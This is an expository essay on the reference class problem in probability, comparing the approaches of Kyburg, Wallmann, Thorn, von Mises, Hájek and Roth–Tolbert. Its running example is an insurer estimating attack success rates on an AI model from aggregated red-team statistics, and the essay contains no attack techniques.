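Wallmann's first criticism is that a small change in the data can make the answer jump. Suppose a wide class has a frequency of exactly 0.20 and a narrower class inside it has an interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The two do not conflict, so precision gives 0.20. If the wide class's frequency is 0.19 instead, they conflict, and specificity gives the whole interval. A change of one percentage point in the wide class's frequency therefore raises the upper bound of the answer by 40 points.

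The jump can be worse with more classes. Wallmann describes a chain of five classes, each inside the next, for which the rules give an interval of 0.4 to 0.8. If one bound in one class is raised from 0.19 to 0.20, the rules instead give an interval between 0.21 and 0.22, which does not overlap with the first.

The insurer could run into this too. Suppose the red team keeps attacking versions in class D and every attempt fails. Once D has 51 failed attempts, its upper bound is just under 7.0%, but its interval still contains B's, which has also come down because D is part of B. The answer is then 0.3–7.0%. With the 52nd failed attempt, D's upper bound falls below B's. The two intervals now conflict, specificity removes B, and the answer becomes C's interval, about 0.3–2.1%. That one additional failed attempt changes the decision on the €30,000 safeguard from undecided to clearly not worth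 buying.

The size of this jump is hard to accept, even though any method with a threshold has jumps, including ordinary significance tests. The 52nd attempt provided about as much evidence as the 51st, so an estimate that responds in proportion to the evidence would barely have moved.

Wallmann also objects that the rules treat all values in an interval alike. When an interval comes from a sample, some values in it fit the sample much better than others. Twelve clean attempts in a row would happen about 96% of the time if the rate in D were 0.3%, but only about 39% of the time if it were 7.6%. The precision rule discards this weak evidence for the lower figure, along with the rest of the data from D. Wallmann's own solution uses such data, by a method closer to partial pooling.

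### Stone's urn

Stone's *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* (1987) makes the same complaint with an example about a bet, which Wallmann retells. The Ace Urn Company fills urns with coloured balls, and 51% of the balls it orders are red. For its Taiwan division, we know only that between 1% and 52% are red. Someone draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan, and we win a meal if we guess whether it is red or black. The Taiwan interval contains 51%, so it does not conflict with the company-wide figure. Precision therefore gives red a probability of 0.51, which means we should guess red. Stone and Wallmann think we should guess black.

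A defender of Kyburg's principles can reply that we have no statistics on how the divisions differ, and so no evidence that the Taiwan urns are unusual. The fact that most of the range is below one half is not a frequency, and to get a probability from it we would have to assume that all the values between 1% and 52% are about equally likely.

But a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that before learning of the 52% limit, we expected the Taiwan division's proportion to be 51%, like the company's, but thought it could be higher or lower. The limit rules out the high values and leaves the low ones, so our expectation should fall. If we had given proportions above 52% more than a 5% chance, and those averaged 70%, our expectation should fall below one half, making black the better guess. Someone who gave the high values almost no chance could still guess red, so Stone's verdict doesn't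 always follow. But the rules give 0.51 in either case, which seems wrong.

### The dispute with Levi and Seidenfeld

The urn example challenges conditionalization, Carnap's rule for updating a prior on new evidence, which Bayesians regard as basic. The philosophers Isaac Levi (1977) and Teddy Seidenfeld (1978) objected that Kyburg's way of choosing a reference class can violate this rule.

A simplified version of the insurer's problem shows how. Suppose the insurer knows that the rate in class A is exactly 2% and that the rate in class D is 1%, 3% or 5%. Kyburg's rules give the following probabilities for the next attack:

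- 5% on learning that the rate in D is 5%
- 2% on learning that it is not 5%, because 2% lies between 1% and 3%
- 2% on learning neither, because 2% lies between 1% and 5%

These figures conflict in the same way as the three for Cheesewright's cough. If s is the probability that the rate in D is 5%, the figures satisfy conditionalization only when s is zero, but the insurer thinks a 5% rate is possible. Schurz avoided the contradiction by lowering the figure for a man without tuberculosis. Kyburg can't do the same, because his rules fix all three figures.

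In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, Kyburg argues that the Bayesian principles for reasoning from samples to frequencies are inconsistent with direct inference. He concludes that we should keep direct inference and use Bayesian methods only where they fit within it. This still allows a good deal of Bayesian reasoning, since, according to *Objective Probability*, any use of Bayes' theorem that known frequencies justify remains legitimate. For example, if the developer had measured the rate in D for a hundred earlier models and found 5% in ten of them, the insurer could set s at about 0.1 and calculate from there.

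So the disagreement is over what to do without such records. A Bayesian insurer has to choose a value for s that will be partly invented. Kyburg's insurer avoids this, but its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Kyburg is right that no statistic supplies s, but the insurer can know that s is above zero without knowing its value, and any value above zero makes the two figures of 2% incompatible. The same reasoning counts against the rules in Stone's example.

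### How an interval can guide action

A person with a single probability can always choose the act with the best expected result. With an interval, the best act may depend on which probability in the interval is used, as it does for the €30,000 safeguard. Kyburg and Teng's *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (1999) proposes acting only when the whole interval favours it, and tests this rule in a betting game.

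A betting game used a possibly biased coin. Before each toss, the game set a random price for a ticket that paid $1 for heads. One player kept a confidence interval for the chance of heads. It bought a ticket if the price was below the interval, sold one if the price was above it, and otherwise did not bet. A Bayesian player started from a flat prior, updated a single estimate and was willing to bet at any price. In a game of 20 tosses with at most 10 bets per player, the interval player earned 39 cents per permitted bet and the Bayesian player earned 32 cents, averaged over coins with five different biases.

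This result favours intervals less than it seems to, because the Bayesian had to bet on the last ten tosses whatever the price, while the interval player could wait for prices that were clearly wrong. Kyburg and Teng acknowledge that this set-up may explain part of the difference, and that a more refined Bayesian strategy needs testing. When both players could bet on all 20 tosses, so that sitting out only lost opportunities, the Bayesian earned 30 cents and the interval player 21. In games of three tosses, when the interval was still very wide, the Bayesian earned 29 cents and the interval player 7. Demanding more confidence also reduced the interval player's earnings in the game with 10 bets, from 41 cents at a confidence level of 70% to 32 at 99%.

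The insurer is closer to the player who has to bet every time. Launching without the safeguard is a bet that the rate is low, and the insurer can decline to bet only by delaying the launch while the red team tests class D. Kyburg and Teng consider charging players a small penalty for declining to bet, which is a fair model of the loss from such a delay.

If the insurer cannot wait, it needs a way to pick a number from the range. Haenni and colleagues explain that on Kyburg's view no degree of belief inside the interval is defensible, because the evidence supports only the bounds. Williamson disagrees and, according to Wallmann, recommends the value closest to one half. For an estimate of 25% with an interval from 10% to 40%, that value is 40%. For the insurer, the same rule gives 7.6%, the top of its range.

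The reason is that this value limits the worst case. Suppose we forecast r, the true rate is p, and we measure the forecast by its squared error. The expected error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² + p(1 − 2r)

For any forecast r below one half, the expected error grows with the rate p, so it is largest when p is at the top of the interval, u. The expected error is then r² + u(1 − 2r), which is smallest when r = u. Forecasting 7.6% therefore gives the insurer the lowest worst-case expected error, provided the rate lies within the interval.

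With this figure the insurer would buy the €30,000 safeguard, expecting it to save €76,000. That is a good purchase if the true rate is 5%, but it loses €20,000 if the rate is 1%. A company that applied the rule to fifty assistants with the same range would expect 7.6% of all attacks to succeed, which would be right only if every assistant were at the top of its range.

Williamson's rule guards against extreme forecasts, but not necessarily against underestimating harm. For rare events it does both, because the value nearest one half is the highest in the range. For a badly defended system whose attack success rate lies between 60% and 90%, however, the rule would give 60%, the lowest figure the data allow.

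## The view that small classes should borrow from larger ones

Partial pooling combines the twelve attempts in class D with data from the larger classes, and it gives D's own attempts more weight as their number grows. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents it as a way to learn from related groups without treating them as identical. Reichenbach's rule and Kyburg's rules both ignore much of the insurer's table, including those twelve attempts.

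How much to rely on a larger class depends on how much smaller classes tend to differ from it. If they hardly differ, the larger class's rate is a good estimate for D and twelve attempts should barely change it, but if they often differ a lot, even twelve attempts matter.

### Treating the small class as a random sample

Thorn gets an answer by counting. Bill is a soldier in Company B, which has 100 soldiers, 25 of them NCOs (non-commissioned officers). He belongs to the ten-person command unit, and all we know about the unit is that either 20% or 30% of its members are NCOs. Thorn treats the unit as one of the many groups of ten that somebody could draw from the company, and asks how many of those groups fit each possibility. A group with two NCOs contains 2 of the 25 NCOs and 8 of the other 75 soldiers. Among groups with either two or three NCOs, the share with two is therefore

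C(25,2) · C(75,8) / [C(25,2) · C(75,8) + C(25,3) · C(75,7)]

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Thorn puts this share at 0.515, which leaves 0.485 for groups with three, and uses the two shares as weights: 0.2 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 0.485 = 0.2485. There is a small slip here, since the formula actually gives weights of 0.526 and 0.474 and an answer of 0.247, but the argument is unaffected. The result is an expected frequency for the narrowest class, which is what Thorn's accuracy theorem requires when the true frequency is unknown.

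If we knew nothing about NCOs in the command unit, the same method would give 25%, the company's rate. Wallmann accepts that result but not the reasoning behind it. In Wallmann's examples, the method gives about 27% if the unit's share of NCOs is either 20% or 40%. If the share is either 20% or 70%, the answer falls to 20.3%, because the method makes seven NCOs 156 times less likely than two.

Raising one possibility can plausibly lower the estimate, since a remote possibility may deserve little weight. But a factor of 156 is a large assumption for a command unit, which one would expect to contain more NCOs than a random group of ten soldiers.

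The weights become more extreme as the groups grow. In a company of 1,000 with the same share of NCOs, 95% of all possible groups of 100 have between 17% and 33% NCOs. If we know only that a unit of 100 has between 20% and 40% NCOs, Thorn's method gives 25.7%. Wallmann points out that the estimate stays the same if the upper limit rises from 40% to 100%. The method nearly ignores what we know about the smaller class, which is the same fault that Stone's urn exposed in Kyburg's precision rule.

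### Why real classes differ more

Wallmann argues that people pick reference classes by features they believe affect the outcome, not at random. They are often right. Smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these groups were random samples of the population.

The insurer's table supports Wallmann. If class B were a random 400 of the 5,000 attempts in class A, it should contain about 8 of the 100 successes. It contains 20, and a random draw would produce that many only about once in 10,000 draws. Someone who applied Thorn's method to tool access before seeing class B's results would have been almost certain that B's success rate was close to 2%.

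Wallmann proposes to replace the random groups with the classes that people actually use, and to find out how much the rates in those classes differ from the rates in the wider classes around them. He calls the result a natural distribution. It serves as the prior, which one then updates on the data from the narrow class:

P(rate = v | data) ∝ P_natural(rate = v) × P(data | rate = v)

Kyburg's rules don't use the second factor, which is how well each rate fits the sample. The prior dominates when the sample is small, but its influence shrinks to almost nothing as the sample grows.

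Nobody has measured the natural distribution. Wallmann suggests collecting a sample of the inferences people make and recording how the rates vary, but leaves this to further research. It is also unclear which inferences should count. Researchers tend to report a subclass when its rate is surprising, so a survey of published subclasses would overstate how much subclasses usually vary. The insurer, by contrast, is interested in class D because D describes its assistant.

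### The estimate for class D

The standard calculation uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe it here: the mean m, which is the rate one would expect before seeing any data from the class, and a weight ν, which counts the prior as if it were ν earlier attempts. After k successes in n attempts, the expected rate is

(mν + k) / (ν + n)

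The estimate for a class is a weighted average of the prior mean and the class's own frequency, k/n. The class's frequency has a weight of n/(ν + n), where ν is the number of attempts the prior is worth. Class D has no successes in 12 attempts. If the prior is worth 50 attempts and its mean is A's 2%, the estimate for D is (0.02 × 50 + 0) / 62, or 1.6%. D's own data has a weight of about 19%.

These are the estimates for other priors:

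| Weight of the prior | Mean of 1% (from C) | Mean of 2% (from A) | Mean of 5% (from B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 50 attempts | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 200 attempts | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 attempts | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

(Strictly, the prior means should leave out D's own attempts, which are part of all three larger classes. That would change B's 5% to 5.2% and the others by much less.)

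None of these estimates is zero, so the insurer does not conclude from twelve failed attempts that its assistant is safe. The estimates also change gradually. With a prior worth 50 attempts and a mean of 5%, the 52nd failed attempt in D lowers the estimate from 2.48% to 2.45%, whereas under Kyburg's rules it cut the top of the range from 7.0% to about 2.1%.

Pooling can also help when the prior is somewhat wrong. With a prior mean of 2% and a weight of 50, the pooled estimate has a smaller expected squared error than D's own frequency if the true rate in D is between about 0.25% and about 14%. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states more generally that pooling helps only if the true value is not too far from the values that the pooling favours. It also recommends checking how much the estimate changes with the strength of pooling, because a large change means that the conclusion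 depends on the choice of pooling method.

By this test, the insurer's conclusion depends heavily on the prior's mean and weight. With a prior mean from A or C, no weight raises the estimate above 3%, the rate at which the €30,000 safeguard breaks even. With B's mean, the safeguard is worth buying if the prior counts for more than 18 attempts. The insurer therefore still has to choose between classes, now as the source of the prior. Pooling reduces the effect of this choice, especially when the weight is low, and further attempts in D would gradually remove it, but with only twelve attempts the choice still determines whether the insurer buys the safeguard.

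### Where the weight comes from

The weight ν given to B's rate describes how closely the rate in D is likely to follow it. The red team's 400 attempts in B determine how precisely we know B's rate, so they don't justify a weight of 400. Even if we knew B's rate exactly, D's could be very different.

The usual way to estimate ν is to see how much the rates vary across many classes of the same kind. If the rates are close together, ν is large. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 offer a rough illustration. If the true rates of the scenarios follow a beta distribution, a ν of about 40 reproduces both the overall success rate in the coding tests and the share of scenarios with no successes. For the computer-use tests, the same calculation gives a ν of about 3.

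With B's 5% as the prior mean, a weight of 40 gives 3.8% for class D, and a weight of 3 gives 1.0%. The safeguard is worth buying at 3.8% but not at 1.0%. The weight of 3 is very uncertain because it rests on a single scenario with successes, and attack scenarios may vary more or less than languages do. Still, two sets of tests on the same model give very different weights, and the insurer would have to argue that one of them resembles its own case, which is again a choice of reference class.

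Class E, the insurer's own assistant, has no red-team attempts, so the formula returns the prior mean. If that mean comes from D, E has the same estimate as D, but E's estimate should be more uncertain because the insurer's assistant may differ from the other Spanish-speaking assistants with tools.

### Two classes with no data on their overlap

If the red team had never made the twelve attempts in D, the insurer would have B's 5% and C's 1% but no data on cases that belong to both. Reichenbach would have drawn no conclusion from these two figures. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), proposes a way to draw one.

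The solution is to form a class of pairs. Take every pair with one member from the first class and one from the second, and keep only the pairs in which both have the outcome or both lack it. The individual we are interested in, paired with himself, belongs to this class. If the two frequencies are r and s, the share of these pairs with the outcome is

rs / [rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)]

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Car ownership is 60% among residents of south-facing flats and 40% among third-floor residents, and the formula gives 50% for Robert. If the two rates were 60% and 70%, it would give about 78%, which is higher than either, because each feature would count as evidence that he owns a car. Thorn argues that the class of pairs is more specific than either original class, so anyone who prefers narrower classes should prefer it.

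A referee objected that one could build other classes in the same way. Using triples with one member from the first class and two from the second would count the second class twice. If the frequencies in the two classes were 75% and 25%, the answer would change from 50% to 25%. To reply, Thorn has to limit how many members a combination may have. He admits that he knows of no direct and compelling argument for this limit, and defends it mainly on the grounds that without it, every direct inference would be defeated.

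For the insurer, the result is too low. Frequencies of 5% and 1% give 0.05%, a twentieth of the lower frequency. The formula's neutral rate is 50%, so B's 5% counts as strong evidence against success. But B's rate is two and a half times the overall rate of 2%, so tool access should raise the estimate.

Using the overall rate as the neutral point fixes this. It is easiest to work with odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence:

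odds in D = (odds in B × odds in C) / odds in A

For rates of 5%, 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2.5%. If tool access made no difference, so that B's rate matched the overall 2%, it would give C's rate of 1%. The formula is equivalent to one that the philosopher John Pollock derived differently, and it agrees with Thorn's when the overall rate is 50%. Thorn objects that the overall rate among all objects is usually tiny and leads to strange results. For instance, if two classes each have a rate of 50% and the overall rate is 1%, the formula gives 99%. This is a good reason not to use "all objects" as the overall class, but a weaker reason not to use the red team's 5,000 attempts.

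The formula is exact if the two features are independent among the successes and also among the failures. Of the 100 successful attempts, 20 were on versions with tools and 5 were in other languages, so about one success should have both features. Of the 4,900 failures, 380 were on versions with tools and 495 were in other languages, so about 38 failures should have both. The estimated success rate for attempts with both features is therefore one in about 39, or 2.5%.

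The red team made only 12 attempts with both features, so independence fails in this data, perhaps only because of how the team divided its work. A more suitable assumption is that tool access multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in every language. That factor is about 2.9 in English, and applying it to the odds in other languages gives a rate of 2.9% for D. With this rate as the prior mean and a weight of 50, the 12 failures lower the estimate to 2.4%.

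Both assumptions fail if two features are dangerous only together. Suppose a safeguard checks every change to a customer's payment details but works only in English. English-language versions with tools are well protected, and versions without tools cannot change payment details in any language. The rates in B and C could both be low while the rate in D was very high, and no combination of the two totals would reveal this. The formula can also overestimate the risk. If two features raise the risk through the same weakness, having both may be no worse than having one, but the formula would give an estimate of 12% from two classes with rates of 5%.

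Twelve failures in a row are some evidence that the combination is not very dangerous. They would happen only about 1% of the time if the rate in D were 30%, but 28% of the time if it were 10%. The insurer could learn more about this from an engineer who knows how the safeguard works than from either total.

Medical statisticians also choose between using one feature at a time and using them all together. Clinical trials often report results for 10 to 30 subgroups, many of them small. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that pool over one grouping, such as age, from models that include every grouping. It cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict better than separate ones, and notes that regulatory guidance has proposed such methods.

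### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the rates of many classes and how much those rates vary, so the data help determine how much weight the prior gets. Researchers have recently begun to use such models on AI systems, though more often to measure abilities than to measure how often attacks succeed.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for this kind of borrowing. They recommend it particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results per group, which are common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall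 rate midway between the two groups, which Luettgau and colleagues count as an advantage, but it is one only if coding and reasoning should count equally. A company that uses the model just for coding should expect a success rate close to 47%.

Their most relevant example for red-teaming uses an agent benchmark of 165 tasks, with ten attempts per task and model, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted this pattern better than a model without such variation. Anthropic's attack scenarios show a similar pattern, with no successes in most of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also separates variation between tasks from chance variation between repeated runs of one task.

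Some evidence suggests that these models are more dependable when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. However, a strong prior also makes a wrong estimate stable, so this result does not show that the estimates were accurate.

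Cross-validation, which tests a model on results left out of the fitting, can show whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five biology tasks. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them, and chose a pooled model by cross-validation. An insurer could run the same check on the developer's data, but with only twelve attempts in D, the check would mostly show how well pooling works for other classes.

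*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to 20,812 pairs of attacks and responses from red-teaming. The model has separate adjustments for the type of risk, the instruction template and the target system, each pooled towards a common average. It estimates how 45 versions of the instructions affect the success rate. The same structure could in principle estimate the success rate for a little-tested combination of risk and system. However, without terms for particular combinations, it would assume, like the odds formula, that the separate effects add up on the log-odds scale.

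*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns against calculating a success rate for each query and then fitting a beta distribution to these rates as if they were exact. With few attempts per query, much of the spread in these rates is sampling error, and the resulting estimates can be overconfident. The paper instead fits the distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, which also avoids problems with rates of exactly zero, such as D's.

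These models still require a prior for the overall rate and the spread. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors and reports the range of results, which combines pooling with something like Kyburg's intervals. It also weights each kind of task by how often users are expected to need it. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another, so raising the second test's weight from 10% to 90% lowers the model's expected success rate from about 87% to 59%.

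For class D, prior means from 1% to 5% and weights from 10 to 200 attempts give estimates from about 0.5% to 4.7%. This range is narrower than the 0.3% to 7.6% from Kyburg's rules, but it still includes the 3% at which the safeguard pays for itself. To narrow it further without new attempts, the insurer would need a reason to think its assistant is more like the versions in B than those in C, or the reverse.

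## The view that one case has no uniquely correct probability

Reichenbach's rule, Kyburg's intervals and partial pooling give the insurer different answers, but all three assume that the next attack has a correct probability of success, even if it is only a range. Some mathematicians and philosophers reject that assumption. In their view, the 5% and the 1% do not conflict, because neither is the one correct probability that the next attack will succeed.

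### Von Mises on Mr X

The mathematician Richard von Mises held the most extreme form of this view. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he considered men whom a life insurer had accepted before they turned forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium. The fraction who died in their forty-first year was 0.011. Yap recounts in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* that von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X, a forty-year-old in this group, has a probability of 0.011 of dying within a year. The figure describes the group, and Mr X also belongs to a larger group that includes similar women and, if he is married, to the smaller group of married men. The death rates in those groups may be quite different.

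Von Mises defined probability in terms of a "collective", an endless series of similar events such as throws of a die. As the series goes on, the share of each outcome must approach a fixed limit, and that limit must be the same in any endless part of the series chosen without regard to the outcomes. He took the failure of gamblers' systems as evidence that such series exist. The probability of an outcome is the limit of its share in the collective. Under this definition, a single throw has no probability because it has no limiting frequency.

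In his review of the book, Broad (1937) pointed out that von Mises did not need the argument about Mr X's many groups. If a probability is by definition a property of an endless series, a single event cannot have one. The argument matters only to people who think that single events do have probabilities, and it shows only that they must say which data a probability is relative to. They can still say that, relative only to the fact that Mr Smith is an Englishman of forty, his probability of reaching forty-one is the share of such Englishmen who do.

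Broad also doubted that deaths fit the definition. One can imagine throwing a die forever, but only a limited number of Englishmen turn forty in a year, and each dies once. A similar doubt applies to red-team results. A team can attack a fixed model as often as it likes, much like throwing a die, but the insurer's assistant will have only one first year.

### Hájek's two problems

Alan Hájek separates two problems in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). The metaphysical problem is whether John Smith has one true probability of surviving the year and, if so, what makes it true. The epistemological problem is which of the available figures should guide what we believe and do about him.

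Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define it from unconditional probabilities:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek argues that every probability is the probability of one thing given another, and that if a probability seems unconditional, the speaker has left out the condition. On this view, asking for the probability that John Smith survives is like asking how far away Madrid is without saying from where. In Venn's example, Smith's probability of surviving is 0.98 given that he is a man of thirty, and 0.20 given that he is a man with cancer. The two figures don't conflict, because they are probabilities given different conditions.

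The epistemological problem remains, because anyone who has to act must still choose a condition. Roth and Tolbert discuss the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black. A white woman there took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat, although all the attendants wore uniforms and he did not. A high proportion of the Black people in the club may well have been attendants, but nobody out of uniform was, and she could see how Franklin was dressed. Her total evidence was enough to settle which figure to use, but the insurer has no frequency for the condition that includes everything it knows.

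Many people regard the reference class problem as an objection to frequency theories such as von Mises's. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it:

- The classical account counts equally possible cases. An attack can succeed or fail, which suggests a probability of one half. If we divide failures into refusals and useless answers, there are three cases and the probability of success falls to one third.
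- The logical account measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. The figure changes with the evidence, so we have to decide which evidence to use.
- The propensity account treats probability as the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. "A man of thirty" and "a man of thirty with cancer" describe different set-ups, and John Smith fits both.
- The subjectivist account treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If her beliefs have to match known frequencies, she needs to know which frequencies.

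Some versions of these accounts escape the problem. A propensity theorist can include the entire state of the world in the set-up, but nobody could then work out the probability. A subjectivist can allow any set of beliefs that obeys the rules of probability. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, points out that someone could then believe to degree 0.99 that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they believe to degree 0.01 that it won't. Hájek calls such versions "no-theory theories" because they do not make clear why probability should guide anyone's actions.

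Thorn thinks the problem is less serious, and complains that people who consider it fatal to objective direct inference usually only describe it. But the single-case probabilities in Thorn's theory are also relative to what a person knows, so the disagreement with Hájek is smaller than it looks. Thorn believes that in many cases we can use good rules to get a definite figure from that knowledge.

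### Two models that fit every class and still disagree

Roth and Tolbert accept that finite data cannot single out a correct probability for one individual, but they argue that the problem shrinks when one makes predictions about many individuals.

Their argument is about models, which here means any method that gives every case a predicted probability. A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class is close to the frequency of the outcome there:

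|average prediction in S − frequency in S| ≤ ε

Here S is the class and ε is the tolerated error. Predicting 2% for each of the red team's 5,000 attempts is consistent with class A but three percentage points too low for class B.

One model can be consistent with many overlapping classes at once. Roth and Tolbert credit this property, called multicalibration, to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). Suppose a model's predictions are too low by d on average in a class that makes up a share μ of all cases. Adding d to every prediction in that class reduces the model's average squared error over all cases by μd². The correction may make the model inconsistent with another class, which then needs its own correction. But each correction reduces the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

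Two models can pass every such test and still make very different predictions. To resolve this, Roth and Tolbert take all the cases where the models differ by more than ε and divide them into two classes, one where the first model's prediction is higher and one where the second's is. In each class, the models' average predictions are more than ε apart. But the outcome has only one frequency in each class, so at least one model must be wrong about it by more than ε/2. One can measure the frequency, find out which model is wrong and correct it.

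The following example is invented. A developer has records of 10,000 deployments over their first year. There are 2,500 of each of four kinds, and 800 deployments (8%) suffered at least one successful attack. The rate was 10% with tools and 6% without, and it was 8% both in English and in other languages. Two analysts build models of the risk:

| Deployments | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 after correction |
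|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, English | 6% | 14% | 7% |
| Tools, other language | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| No tools, English | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| No tools, other language | 2% | 10% | 3% |

Both models match the overall rate and all four rates by tools and by language, yet they differ by eight points on every deployment.

Model 1 predicts a higher risk than Model 2 for deployments with tools in other languages and for those without tools in English. On these 5,000 deployments, Model 1's predictions average 12% and Model 2's average 4%. Suppose the records show successful attacks on 550 of them, or 11%. Model 2 predicted 200, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 30, so Model 2's predictions for this group are wrong and need to go up by seven percentage points. Suppose also that attacks succeeded on 250 of the other 5,000 deployments, or 5%. Model 2 predicted 12% for that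 group, so those predictions need to come down by seven points.

After these corrections, the models differ by only one point on every deployment. Model 2's average squared error has fallen by 0.07², from about 0.077 to 0.072. The models' disagreement was enough to identify the 5,000 deployments, so nobody had to argue that they formed a natural class.

For a deployment like the insurer's, one model still predicts 14%, and the other's prediction has risen from 6% to 13%. These are still averages over 2,500 deployments. If half of those deployments had a risk of 1% and half a risk of 25%, and the records contained nothing to distinguish them, both models would pass the tests equally well.

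### How much data the result needs

Under the full theorem, with enough data, any two models can be adjusted so that their predictions are within ε of each other on all but a share ε of cases, without increasing either model's squared error. In Roth and Tolbert's example, ε is 5% and both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1. About 34,000 observations are then enough for 95% confidence, ignoring constant factors. The number of observations needed doesn't depend on how many features the models use.

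For red-team results, an ε of 5% is too coarse. The insurer's figures of 1% and 5% are four percentage points apart, so two models that gave these predictions would count as agreeing. With an ε of 1% and a squared error of 0.02, which is typical when about 2% of attempts succeed, the same formula gives roughly four million observations. That figure is for the worst case, and the invented models needed far fewer observations because their disagreement was large and covered every deployment.

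The exception for a small share of cases matters more to the insurer, because class D contains 12 of the 5,000 attempts, or 0.24%. One model could predict 0% for class D and another 40%, and if they agreed about everything else, the theorem would not require any correction, even with ε at 1%. Two models can also agree because both are uninformative. If both had predicted 8% for all 10,000 deployments, there would have been no disagreement to learn from.

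The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one stable distribution and that somebody records the outcomes. An AI developer has some of the data this requires. A judge scores each of its red team's attempts, so those outcomes are recorded, and a popular model may have thousands of deployments.

Outcome data from those deployments is much harder to get. Customers may not notice or report a successful attack, and the missing reports would bias the models. Customers with better monitoring would report more successful attacks, so a model could overestimate the danger of well-monitored deployments. The distribution is also unlikely to stay the same for long, because developers replace their AI models and attackers change their methods.

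Harms in different deployments are also unlikely to be independent. Deaths among people with life insurance are mostly unrelated, but deployments of one model share its weaknesses, so a single new attack could work on thousands of them in the same week. Records of 10,000 deployments may therefore contain much less information than records of 10,000 insured people.

A developer could still use the method on its red-team attempts, where it has the outcomes, and would get better predictions about further attempts by the same red team. This would help because the developer makes many decisions and can tolerate some errors if its predictions are right on average. But the insurer is deciding about one assistant, which could be one of the theorem's exceptions.

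### The reply that all cases are single cases

One reply to von Mises, in the spirit of John Pollock's work on direct inference, is that all cases are single cases. A collective of throws consists of single throws, and a life insurer sells each policy on a single life. If single cases had no probabilities, it would be hard to see how anyone could use the probability of a collective.

Von Mises could answer that a life insurer needs only the group's rate. If 11 in every 1,000 customers die each year, the insurer can charge everyone the same premium and cover its costs without estimating Mr X's own chance of dying.

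This works only while the group stays the same. Suppose half of the men are married and die at a rate of 0.8%, while the rest die at 1.4%. A rival insurer that offers married men a lower premium will attract them, leaving the first insurer with customers who die at a rate of 1.4% but pay premiums based on 1.1%. The 1.1% figure was correct for the original group, but the insurer loses money by using it for each customer. The insurer therefore has to choose a class for Mr X, whether or not it calls the resulting rate his probability.

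So the reply refutes the claim that we can do without probabilities for single cases. But it does not show that each case has only one correct probability, and Hájek can agree with all of it. The reply also applies to predictions at scale, because a developer's 10,000 deployments in one year are together a single case, and the developer has to decide which earlier years to compare them with.

### Fuller and Devanesan on a patient's risk

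Medicine has the same problem, since doctors use results from groups to treat individuals. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a chart that helps patients decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Of 100 people in a low-risk population, three will have a heart attack within ten years if none of them takes a statin, and two will if they all do.

Doctors usually say that the patient has a 3% risk and that the drug lowers it to 2%. Fuller takes this to be a claim about a propensity, a physical tendency in the patient, and has several objections. Heart attacks result from fatty deposits in the arteries, and it isn't obvious that chance plays any part in this. If people do have such tendencies, the average may be a poor guide to most of them, since the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% in common subgroups. Studies also don't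 measure any one person's tendency. We can learn how a die tends to land by examining it, but the chart is more like a report that 3 of the 100 balls in an urn are grey, which gives no specific information about the ball we have drawn.

Fuller proposes treating the 3% as a credence, the degree of belief a doctor ought to have given this evidence. Differences between patients then do not make the figure inaccurate, because it represents the doctor's uncertainty about which kind of patient this is. The doctor can compare a credence of 3% without the drug with one of 2% with it. The comparison would be the same whether, in every 100 patients, the drug prevented one heart attack and caused none or prevented three and caused two.

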